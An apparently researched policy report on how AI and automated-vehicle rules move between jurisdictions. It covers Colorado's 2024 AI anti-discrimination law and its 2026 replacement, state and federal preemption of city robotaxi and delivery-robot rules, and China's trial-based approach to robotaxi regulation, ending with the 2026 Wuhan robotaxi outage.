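### Where the wording came from

According to MultiState, Colorado's legislators modelled their bill on one in Connecticut. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the legislation to a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The resemblance between the two bills is weak evidence that Colorado was following Connecticut, since legislators from several states had been working on the idea together.

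Connecticut's governor then threatened a veto, which effectively killed the bill there. Colorado's legislature passed its version the next day, the last of its session. The Colorado bill had moved quickly. Senators introduced it on 10 April, the House received it on 3 May and passed it 41 to 22, and both chambers had finished by 8 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto, complaining that legislators had rushed the bill without studying which gaps in existing law it would fill.

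Some of the wording came from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. The Act exempts from its high-risk category systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" or that detect "deviations from prior decision-making patterns" without replacing a human assessment. Colorado's law contains both phrases, in the same order, and two legislatures are very unlikely to have written the second one independently. But Colorado took only part of the European design and did not ban any uses of AI, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* points out.

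Workday, which sells hiring software, also provided draft language for bills on automated decisions in several states, Recorded Future News reported in March 2024. Colorado's law doesn't appear to be copied directly from a vendor's draft. A 2023 California bill that Workday supported covered a tool only if it was the "controlling factor" in a decision, while Colorado's law covered any AI output that assisted a decision and could have altered it.

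Industry and civil liberties groups both kept working on the text after it passed. BSA (2024), a software industry group, marked up the whole act with its changes, and the ACLU listed loopholes in the act's definitions. Both documents are on the legislature's website.

### Two years of second thoughts

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 and criticised it in a letter the same day. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He also objected to the law's central idea, writing that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct while this one regulated results "regardless of intent" (Kiowa County Press, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*). He asked industry and others to "fine tune" the law before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as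 He Urges Changes*, 2024).

Most new laws take effect within months, but Colorado's AI law gave companies until February 2026 to comply. MultiState thought that date might be the law's most important provision, because it gave legislators two sessions to amend the law. They failed to agree on amendments in the first session. In August 2025 they moved the deadline to 30 June 2026, according to Boyle in *Colorado*.

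The events that followed came close together:

- **17 March 2026:** a working group that Polis had convened published a replacement bill.
- **9 April:** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law.
- **24 April:** the Justice Department announced that it was joining the case on xAI's side.
- **27 April:** a federal magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement.
- **14 May:** Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, the replacement.

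xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) made a different argument, based on equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and that it exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. The exemption is narrower than that sounds. It applied to companies that used a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and it did not mention choosing among them.

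No court ruled on these arguments. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the pause, because legislators might soon change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called the department's intervention the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation.

The order of events suggests that xAI's lawsuit did not cause the law's replacement. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group had published its proposal, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), more than three weeks before xAI sued, and the bill that passed has almost the same title. The suit may still have affected the timing. Nobody had introduced a bill as late as 28 April, and legislators who disliked the compromise now had less reason to hold out, since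 the old law was no longer going to be enforced on 30 June.

### Old and new, clause by clause

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repealed the 2024 provisions and wrote new ones in their place.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer how to produce an output | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in decisions about a person, with a list of exclusions |
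| Link to the decision | The output assists the decision and could alter it | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required, with an exemption for many small deployers | Not required; companies keep records for three years |
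| What developers tell deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and how they tested for discrimination | Uses, limits, categories of training data, and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | The main reasons, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role in it; further details on request |
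| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Not required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

Lawyers disagree about whether the new law covers more or less than the old one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, which considers the new scope broader. Zweifel-Keegan, writing for a privacy professionals' association in *A view from DC* (2026), calls it narrower. Each view is partly right. The definition of the technology has widened, because a simple scoring formula may now count even if it infers nothing, but the test that links the software to the decision has become stricter in one respect. For example,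 hiring software might give a low score to an applicant whom the employer would have rejected anyway for lacking a required licence. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the score could have altered the outcome. The employer may owe her nothing under the new law, because the score did not affect the decision.

The new law ends the exemption for small employers, but the remaining duties are lighter. Its main duties all begin after someone decides to use the software, or after a person has lost out because of it. It does not require any company to test a system for bias.

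The new law is better than the old one at deciding who pays. If a rejected applicant sues under the state's existing discrimination law, the court must divide the fault between the software vendor and the employer. If it finds the vendor 60% at fault for $100,000 of damages, the vendor's share is $60,000. The law voids contract clauses that would shift that share back onto the employer. The vendor isn't liable if the employer used the software in a way that the vendor neither intended nor advertised.

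### The attorney general's draft rules

The phrase "materially influence" now serves the same purpose in Colorado's law as "substantially assist" does in New York, and the legislature left the attorney general to clarify it. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reported that the first draft, from August 2026, offered two possible standards. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the public hearing was on 26 October.

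The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant and the decision-maker reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it. The presumption therefore covers a recruiter who reviews the output but reaches the same conclusion on independent grounds. The employer can rebut it, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate software.

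The objection is partly fair, because agreement between a recruiter and a program is weak evidence that the program influenced the recruiter. If each independently rejects 80% of applicants, they will still agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But only the employer has records of how the recruiter decided. Colorado's draft makes the employer produce that evidence, whereas employers in New York could decide that the law did not cover them.

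The Chamber had other complaints:

- Companies would have to name each source of personal data, including particular data brokers, when the statute asks for "types, categories, and sources".
- Applicants could ask for their own scores or rankings, which the Chamber fears would let people work out how a model operates.
- If another company holds the data, the deployer would have 15 days to give the applicant a list of every such company.
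- Companies would have little time to prepare. The Chamber wants at least 12 months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general's office has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

Other technology and banking groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their request is reasonable for duties that depend on the details of the rules, which may become final only days before the law takes effect.

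The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay made the opposite criticism. They called the draft a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer testified that many of its rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The rules could also restore a rejected applicant's right to the main reasons for the decision. The 2024 law included that right, but the 2026 law mentions only the decision and the system's role in it. The August draft again called for the principal reasons and treated a vague reference to "internal policies" as insufficient, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

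The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Once the rules are final, the lawsuit's deadlines resume, and xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). The suit will be harder to argue now that the law no longer includes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination or the diversity exemption. xAI could still challenge the required disclosures as compelled speech.

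### What other states did with the template

Virginia's legislature passed the closest copy of Colorado's law in early 2025. The bill kept the high-risk category, the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, but it covered a system only if the system's output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, saying it would burden businesses. Colorado's law had not yet taken effect, so neither the legislators nor the governor could point to how it had worked.

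In late 2024, Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who belonged to the same multistate working group, proposed a bill that followed the template, with rules for high-risk systems and impact assessments. The law that took effect in January 2026 instead bars people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone does not prove intent. This is much closer to what Polis had wanted from Colorado's legislature than to the law it passed in 2024. It is also much harder for a job applicant to use, because hiring software can put women at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

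Connecticut, where the template began, settled for a narrower law in 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the law took effect in October and, among other things, requires employers giving official notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved.

Illinois left out the high-risk category and impact assessments from the start. House Bill 3773, signed in August 2024 and in effect since January 2026, adds AI to the state's existing Human Rights Act and forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Applicants can bring their own complaints under the act, whereas neither version of Colorado's law lets them sue for a missing notice or explanation.

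California's privacy agency wrote rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law, and they also begin on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when the technology replaces human decision-making. An employer falls outside them if a recruiter understands the software's score, weighs it with other information and has the authority to reject it, but the same employer falls under Colorado's law if the score affects the outcome. Where California's rules apply, they often go further, because a business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An exception covers some hiring tools that work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully.

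Colorado's second law appears to borrow from these regulations. Both define "automated decision-making technology" as technology that processes personal data (California says "personal information") and "uses computation". California's definition then requires that the technology replace human judgment, while Colorado's also includes technology that guides or assists it, so Colorado's rule covers more. Little of the European wording remains, apart from the phrase "narrow procedural tasks" in the list of exclusions.

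### Correction or retreat?

Supporters of the rewrite regard it as the repair that Polis had asked for when he signed the first law. Senate President James Coleman, one of the sponsors, called it the result of "years of work" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Support extended well beyond industry, with the state's ACLU, a disability coalition and an economic justice group testifying for the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026). Its sponsors came from both parties, while those of the 2024 bill were all Democrats. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who led the first law, also led the second.

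Critics can point out that, as the table shows, the legislature removed the duty to prevent discrimination, the assessments that might have found it and the duty to report it. Business groups had opposed those parts from the beginning, and the federal government was challenging the law in court when the replacement passed. The advocates' support does not prove that they preferred the new version, since they may have feared another delay or no law at all.

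Both accounts are partly right, but the pressure came mainly from the governor and industry, and it began on the day the law was signed. The federal suit came too late to shape the replacement's main design. The legislature also had no experience with the law to learn from, because nobody had completed an assessment under it and neither its benefits nor its costs were known. The replacement was untested too. The Chamber complained in 2024 that legislators had not studied the need for the law, and in October 2026 that the state had not calculated what the new rules would cost.

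The delay made the law easier to replace. Few companies had built their business around the 2024 definitions, and no auditors or vendors yet depended on the requirements, so the law had almost none of the defenders who can make a law hard to change once it is in force. The delay also meant there was no evidence of the law's effects, and it gave opponents two years to lobby.

New York City's experience suggests that a law based on notices, like Colorado's new one, will depend heavily on how actively the attorney general enforces it. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Penalties can be far higher than in New York, up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection act, according to Mondaq (2026). From January 2028 the attorney general must also report to legislators each year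 how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct violations. Both that duty and the 60-day correction period expire on 1 January 2030, so legislators will get only two of these reports.

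## What happens when a state overrides its cities, or Washington overrides the states?

A state that bars its cities from regulating robotaxis or delivery robots gives companies one set of rules, but a city with a complaint about those rules then has to persuade the legislature to change them. Congress can override the states in the same way, though it has not yet done so for AI or automated vehicles. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress.

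### What the clauses forbid

Some state preemption clauses restrict cities much more than others. When Nevada rewrote its law in 2017, it barred local governments from charging fees on automated vehicles, and Virginia's 2020 law stops them from licensing delivery robots or charging for them. Florida and Texas, among others, prohibit cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or service, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO). California's own permit system displaces city permits. NACTO expects Washington State and Illinois to leave their cities some authority.

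An older MultiState guide counted 14 states that barred local rules on automated vehicles. That count is probably higher today, since about 20 states allowed testing without a driver at the time and 26 now allow full deployment. The Great Plains Institute's July 2026 playbook for local governments, *Aligning Autonomous Vehicles with Sustainability Goals*, gives no new total but reports that many state laws limit local regulation.

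*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article that Bryant Walker Smith co-wrote, says Uber and Lyft bypassed cities in the 2010s by encouraging customers to lobby state legislators to legalise ride-hailing and, often, to override local rules. Arizona later applied its ride-hailing statute to robotaxis, except for the parts that make sense only for a human driver. Where states both overrode local ride-hailing rules and extended their ride-hailing laws to robotaxis, cities may have lost their say over robotaxis before the first one appeared.

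A city that can't regulate companies may still be able to negotiate contracts with them. Arlington, Texas, built automated vehicles into its public transport, although the state bars cities from regulating them. San Francisco's airport has a pilot program with reporting requirements and fixed pick-up areas. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and a company that needs nothing from the city has no reason to sign.

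### Maryland's robot law

Maryland legalised delivery robots in 2021, a year after neighbouring Virginia barred its cities from licensing them, and left local governments with more say. According to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*, a company must give 30 days' notice to every county and municipality where it plans to operate and "comply with local laws". It must also file an emergency plan that includes how its robots respond to emergency vehicles and how to disable one.

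Much of the rest of Maryland's law resembles other states' laws. It allows robots of up to 550 pounds, and it doesn't treat someone who only "arranges for and dispatches" a robot as an operator, a phrase that also appears in Virginia's, Idaho's and Ohio's laws. Maryland's legislators therefore probably started from the companies' template and rewrote the part about local power, an example of reinvention.

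The law doesn't make clear how far a county can restrict robots, because it also authorises them on any sidewalk in the state. A county could presumably set conditions near a school, but a company might challenge an outright ban.

Companies have made little use of the law. The state consulted Amazon, FedEx, Starship and others about a pilot that ran until June 2022, but only one company applied. Since then, Kiwibot and Starship have filed four emergency plans, all for universities. Local rules may have deterred companies, or campuses may suit their business. Starship also chose a campus for its 2019 trial in Pittsburgh. Still, the law shows that a state can legalise robots while letting its counties regulate them.

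### Do city rules lead to state ones?

Each new local rule can make a state law more or less likely. It may show legislators that an idea is workable and popular, or it may satisfy the people who wanted it most, who then stop pressing the state. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, call these the snowball effect and the pressure valve effect.

Shipan and Volden used event history analysis to track antismoking laws in all 50 states from 1975 to 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or the sale of single cigarettes. For each state and year, they measured the share of the population living in cities that already had a similar rule.

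On average, local rules made no detectable difference, apparently because the two effects cancelled out. The picture changed when they took account of how professional each legislature was, using an index of features such as pay, staff and session length. The effect of local coverage on the log odds of a state law was then:

−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

At an index of 0, each extra percentage point of the population living under local rules cut the odds of a state law by about 4%. The effect was zero at an index of 0.32 (4.54 / 14.03). At 0.5, roughly Michigan's score, each extra point raised the odds by about 2.5%. Local rules can make a state law less likely (the pressure valve effect) or more likely (the snowball effect). The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states, the two were nearly balanced in about a third, and the snowball effect was stronger in the rest.

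Legislators' pay gave a similar result. For restaurants, the estimated chance that a state would pass a law in a given year was:

| Legislators' annual pay, in 2000 dollars | No one living under local restaurant rules | Half the population living under them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Lobbies mattered too, though the evidence is weaker and comes mainly from the rules on single cigarettes. Local rules made a state law more likely where health groups were among the ten most influential lobbies, and less likely where they were not in the top 20.

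California's robotaxi rules fit the snowball pattern. Its legislature was among the best paid in Shipan and Volden's study, and unions, fire crews and the League of California Cities turned local complaints into bills such as SB 1246. On delivery robots, the best-organised lobby has usually been a company, so a strict city rule might prompt it to seek state preemption, as the tobacco industry did in response to strict smoking rules. Shipan and Volden left preemption out of their analysis because too few states had tried it, so their results describe cities that were mostly free to act.

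### Washington and state AI laws

In November 2025, supporters of a federal ban on state AI rules tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The National League of Cities' *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025) warned that the ban would discourage communities from experimenting with AI in their own services. The ban did not become law. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relies on lawsuits and money to counter state AI rules.

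The order told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it.

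Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. He has a strong point about the order, because a president can't repeal a state law by order. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

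Threats to funding can work when Congress makes them. In 1992 it told states to stop shops from selling cigarettes to minors or risk losing grants for substance abuse treatment. Shipan and Volden found that the odds of a state restricting the sale of single cigarettes then tripled, while the other two kinds of antismoking law showed no such rise. The 2025 order also puts grant money at risk, but the president set its condition, not Congress, so states have more reason to wait and see whether the courts uphold it.

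There is little evidence that states have given in to federal pressure. Colorado's rewrite of its AI law is the clearest example of a state softening a law under that pressure, but a state working group had published the new version's design before the Justice Department joined xAI's suit. Bills that legislators quietly dropped or never introduced would be harder to find.

Federal debate can also slow states down even without a threat. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* describes research by Shipan, Volden and a co-author, who found that when Congress discussed a reform, states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies became less likely to pass their own. Those legislatures may have hoped that Congress would deal with the problem. If the same happens with AI, a federal bill that never passes could leave states without any rules.

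The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the June draft with the three-year suspension. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law or state rules for those who deploy or use AI.

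New York City's hiring law would therefore probably survive, since it regulates employers. New Jersey's 2022 bill, which required the seller to provide the audit, would be more at risk if courts counted vendors of hiring software as developers. The federal bill could push states towards regulating employers, who usually know less about the software.

In November Trahan called for the bill to set a floor, which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive the midterms but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. A floor would let states keep fixing their own laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to prevent discrimination, while Illinois's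 lets applicants bring their own complaints, and it isn't obvious which protects an applicant more.

### Washington and automated vehicles

Congress has been trying to pass a law on automated vehicles since at least 2017. A House bill that year, H.R. 3388, would have stopped states and cities from regulating the cars' "design, construction, mechanical systems, hardware and software systems, or communications systems", according to Streetsblog NYC's *Congress and Auto Industry Move to Ban Cities From Regulating Self-Driving Cars* (2017). An industry coalition wanted a single national framework. City and environmental groups opposed the bill because it would have taken authority from city transport officials.

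The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local rules that prohibit deploying automated passenger vehicles. A House committee approved a large transport package in the spring but left the bill out, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Eno thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a measure this session, partly because neither party has a settled position on jobs or preemption.

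For trucks, the package would let the federal truck safety agency override state laws it finds stricter than federal rules. Trahan wants the reverse for AI, a federal minimum that states can exceed. A state that discovered a danger after its first driverless trucks arrived might have no power to respond. California's requirement of a million test miles could be an early target.

The National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority* is a joint appeal from governors, mayors, legislators and road officials. The governors are asking Congress to preserve an authority over roads that many of their own states deny to cities.

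Unions have made local control a condition of their support for state bills on driverless vehicles. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that by May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had blocked bills favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states, including New York and Maryland. The Teamsters say they will fight any bill that doesn't require a human operator and let communities set their own rules. They may value local rules partly because each city gives them another chance to keep drivers employed.

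### One rule or many?

Companies say that different rules in each place make expansion expensive, and Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes the patchwork as potentially the next big obstacle to robotaxis. The Great Plains Institute cites estimates that entering a city already takes up to two years and $15 million to $30 million.

Robotaxis also cross city limits all day. Suppose a metropolitan area has 20 cities of equal size, and trips are equally likely to start and end in any of them. If five cities ban robotaxis, a company can serve only trips that start and end in the other 15, which is (15/20)², or 56%, of all trips. Bans in a quarter of the cities would block 44% of trips, and people in the other cities would lose rides too.

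This is a good argument against local bans, but a weak one against local rules in general. A city that sets its own pick-up areas, or requires a company to answer the fire department's calls, doesn't stop a car from passing through. The SELF DRIVE Act's clause on rules that prohibit deployment fits the problem much more closely than Texas's ban on all city rules.

Other governments can also learn from local rules. In July 2026 the District of Columbia's council held a hearing on a bill that would allow robotaxis, limit their numbers and tax them by the mile to fund transit and support for workers. Charles Allen, who wrote the bill, sees an advantage in being a "second mover" that can study earlier deployments. The District would have less to learn if every earlier city had followed the same rule.

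The harm from a bad rule also falls on local residents. When Waymo announced in 2024 that it would expand to Atlanta, disabled residents assumed it would provide wheelchair-accessible vans, as it does in San Francisco, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*. Waymo's robotaxis themselves can't carry a wheelchair user who needs a ramp. Georgia bars local regulation of ride-hailing and automated vehicles, so even a sympathetic city council can do little more than ask Waymo to provide the vans.

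### San Francisco in 2023

San Francisco's dispute with California over Cruise and Waymo is a good test of both arguments. The state DMV decides whether robotaxis may operate there, and the state utilities commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The city can object but has no vote in either decision.

By June 2023, San Francisco officials were complaining that police could not ticket a car with no driver, and that police and fire crews didn't know what to do when one blocked a street or an emergency vehicle. On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved paid driverless service by Cruise and Waymo anyway. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made the company halve its fleet. On 2 October, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her.

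A city veto might have prevented that crash, but it would probably have stopped Waymo too. Waymo kept operating after Cruise's suspension, and in March 2024 the commission let it expand towards Silicon Valley and into Los Angeles. Given Waymo's reported safety record, a citywide ban would probably have led to more injuries. The state had the legal power and staff to suspend one company while letting the other operate, and it suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full video.

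San Francisco was right about the everyday problems, and California was slow to address them. The state's rules on the ticketing and fire-crew complaints took effect in July 2026, three years later, and the duty to send a technician starts in July 2028. If San Francisco had been able to require an emergency phone line in 2023, the state could have studied three years of response times before its own rule began. San Diego might also have had a tested rule to copy instead of a list of complaints. The evidence would have been available to other cities too, though Chicago's use of Pittsburgh's pilot suggests they might not have examined it closely.

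The state could have kept the decision about who may operate and let the city set rules for cars that block its streets. But a hostile city could then demand a response time no company could meet, which would amount to a ban. Critics made a similar objection to the 10-minute deadline in the first version of SB 1246. A state that wants both safe services and local experiments would have to limit how strict a city's rule can be and let cities differ within that limit.

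## Do local rules spread differently when a national government runs the trials?

China's cities write their own robotaxi rules, but within limits that national ministries set. The ministries approve car models for sale, choose some of the trial cities and can stop new permits everywhere at once. A ministry can therefore adopt one city's rule and pass it on to every other city, which is rare in the United States.

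### From point to surface

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described this pattern in 2008 as "experimentation under hierarchy". China's national leaders set a goal and leave the method open. Some local governments try methods, usually with a senior official's backing. Ministries then pick the trials they judge successful, promote them as models and write them into national policy. Chinese officials call this going "from point to surface", and Heilmann traced it to land reforms the Communist Party carried out before taking power in 1949.

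American states decide for themselves whether to copy another state's rules. In Heilmann's account of China, a local experiment survives and spreads only if higher officials let it. He thought this method had worked well for economic reforms that also benefited local officials, but less well for public services, which need both pressure from citizens and strict enforcement from above. The method is therefore better suited to attracting robotaxi investment to a city than to dealing with blocked roads and stranded passengers.

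Local and national rules have developed together:

| | Cities | National ministries |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Beijing, then Shanghai, issue road-test rules | Three ministries issue a national testing norm |
| 2019–2021 | Shanghai licenses trial services | A new norm covers trial services as well as tests |
| 2022–2023 | Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong district pass local laws | A notice opens a pilot for approving Level 3 and Level 4 cars |
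| 2025 | Local laws take effect in Wuhan and Beijing; Shanghai issues its first operating permits | The industry ministry approves two Level 3 models |
| 2026 | Shenzhen amends its law; Changsha publishes one | The ministries freeze new permits, then issue a mandatory safety standard |

Rules for trial services, which carry passengers or goods on set routes, seem to have started locally and then spread nationally. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025), the city issued China's first licences for these services in 2019, two years before the national norm covered them.

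The national norm then became a template itself. Shenzhen's transport bureau cites the 2021 norm as the basis for its draft testing rules, which would open more roads "from point to surface". Two Chinese cities with similar testing rules may therefore have drawn on the same ministry norm without copying each other, much like the American states that got their robot bills from Starship.

### Shenzhen's law and its mistake

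Shenzhen passed China's first local law on automated vehicles in June 2022. The *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (Shenzhen People's Congress, 2022) let companies sell a car in the city if it appeared in either the national catalogue of approved models or a new Shenzhen catalogue. No American state has a comparable power, because federal standards govern the safety of new vehicles. The law also required cars to send safety data to a government platform, and let a company that had tested elsewhere reuse its paperwork.

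Shanghai's Pudong district followed five months after Shenzhen. Shenzhen's law and the Shanghai People's Congress's *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) both open by invoking the "basic principles" of national law. The shared wording is weak evidence of copying, because places with the power to adapt national law to local needs routinely use it. China's national legislature has given both Shenzhen and Pudong that power, so it had already influenced where the boldest local rules would appear.

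One flaw in Shenzhen's law was that it required a driver in every Level 4 car, ready to take over on request, although Level 4 normally means that the car needs no such person. Only Level 5 cars could run without a driver. Robotaxis are Level 4, so those without a driver apparently had to rely on the separate rules for trials. The law also made the driver pay first for a crash, even if the software was driving. The driver could then claim the money back from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame.

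Shenzhen's legislature passed an amendment on 25 May that took effect on 1 July (Shenzhen municipal gazette, 2026). It makes the driver of a Level 4 or 5 car responsible for violations and crashes when the automated system is off, and the car's owner or manager responsible when it is on. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) called this the law's first major revision, so the original rule had lasted nearly four years.

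The amendment also lets the city explore opening all its roads to trials. Many people online thought this meant driverless taxis would operate across Shenzhen from 1 July. China's official rumour-refuting platform (2026) replied that the city had only gained the authority to expand trials gradually and had no policy yet on commercial pilots.

Cities also compete for companies and national recognition. When Changsha Evening News (2026) asked how the city's new law would help its car industry, an official pointed to Changsha's five national-level designations for automated driving. Cities are cooperating more, too. In January 2026, six cities around the Pearl River, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou, began recognising one another's approvals for tests and trial services.

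### What trials overstate

A ministry that extends a policy after a successful trial needs to know whether it would succeed elsewhere. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines how well China's central government has judged this. It uses 19,812 government documents to study 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020.

The study found three problems. First, ministries tended to run trials in richer places. In over 80% of the experiments, the trial sites were more economically developed than other places, according to the working-paper version. Much of this came from conflicting incentives at different levels of government. Second, local politicians put more effort into the trials than they could repeat when the policy went national. Third, the central government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the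 results.

These problems can add up. Suppose a ministry tests a rule that robotaxi companies must clear a stalled car within ten minutes, and companies meet the deadline 90% of the time in rich cities and 50% of the time in poorer ones.

1. Nine of the ten trial cities are rich, so the average is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86%.
2. Local officials want the trial to succeed and put more traffic police on the streets, which raises the figure to 92%.
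3. Only three in ten cities nationwide are rich, and the extra police go back to other work. The national figure is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%.

The trial overstated the rule's success rate by 30 percentage points, 24 from the choice of cities and 6 from the extra police. The rule may still be worth having, but a ministry that expects 92% will be badly prepared for cities that reach only 50%.

Wang and Yang's data end before Shenzhen passed its law and cover every kind of policy, so they cannot show that robotaxi trials had the same problems. The choice of cities looks similar, though, since the early leaders, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, are among China's richest. American legislatures also learn from unrepresentative places. Phoenix has wide roads and little snow, so its robotaxi record is a poor guide to how the cars would do in Boston in January. But no American ministry uses Phoenix's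 record to require Boston to adopt the same rule.

### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries. A Chinese technology column (2026) reported that the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud servers and that their safety software had then stopped them where they were, as designed. It described rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

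The national government responded quickly. In April three agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxi trials and told them to review their programmes, as Bloomberg reported in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They also stopped issuing new licences, so no company could add cars, start a test or enter another city. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not failed, kept their existing services but could not expand. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that the review ended in late June and that permits gradually resumed in some cities.

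It was at least the second such freeze. Regulators had stopped approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. National regulators can therefore respond to public anger as well as to safety evidence.

A longer-lasting correction may come from the new national standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) says manufacturers must test a system on tracks and roads while developing it. CCTV Finance (2026) adds that outside inspectors must check the system, and that it must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. According to the technology column, a late draft also required a car to cope on its own when its connection or remote help fails. That would address the apparent cause in Wuhan,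 though the drafters may have planned the clause before the outage.

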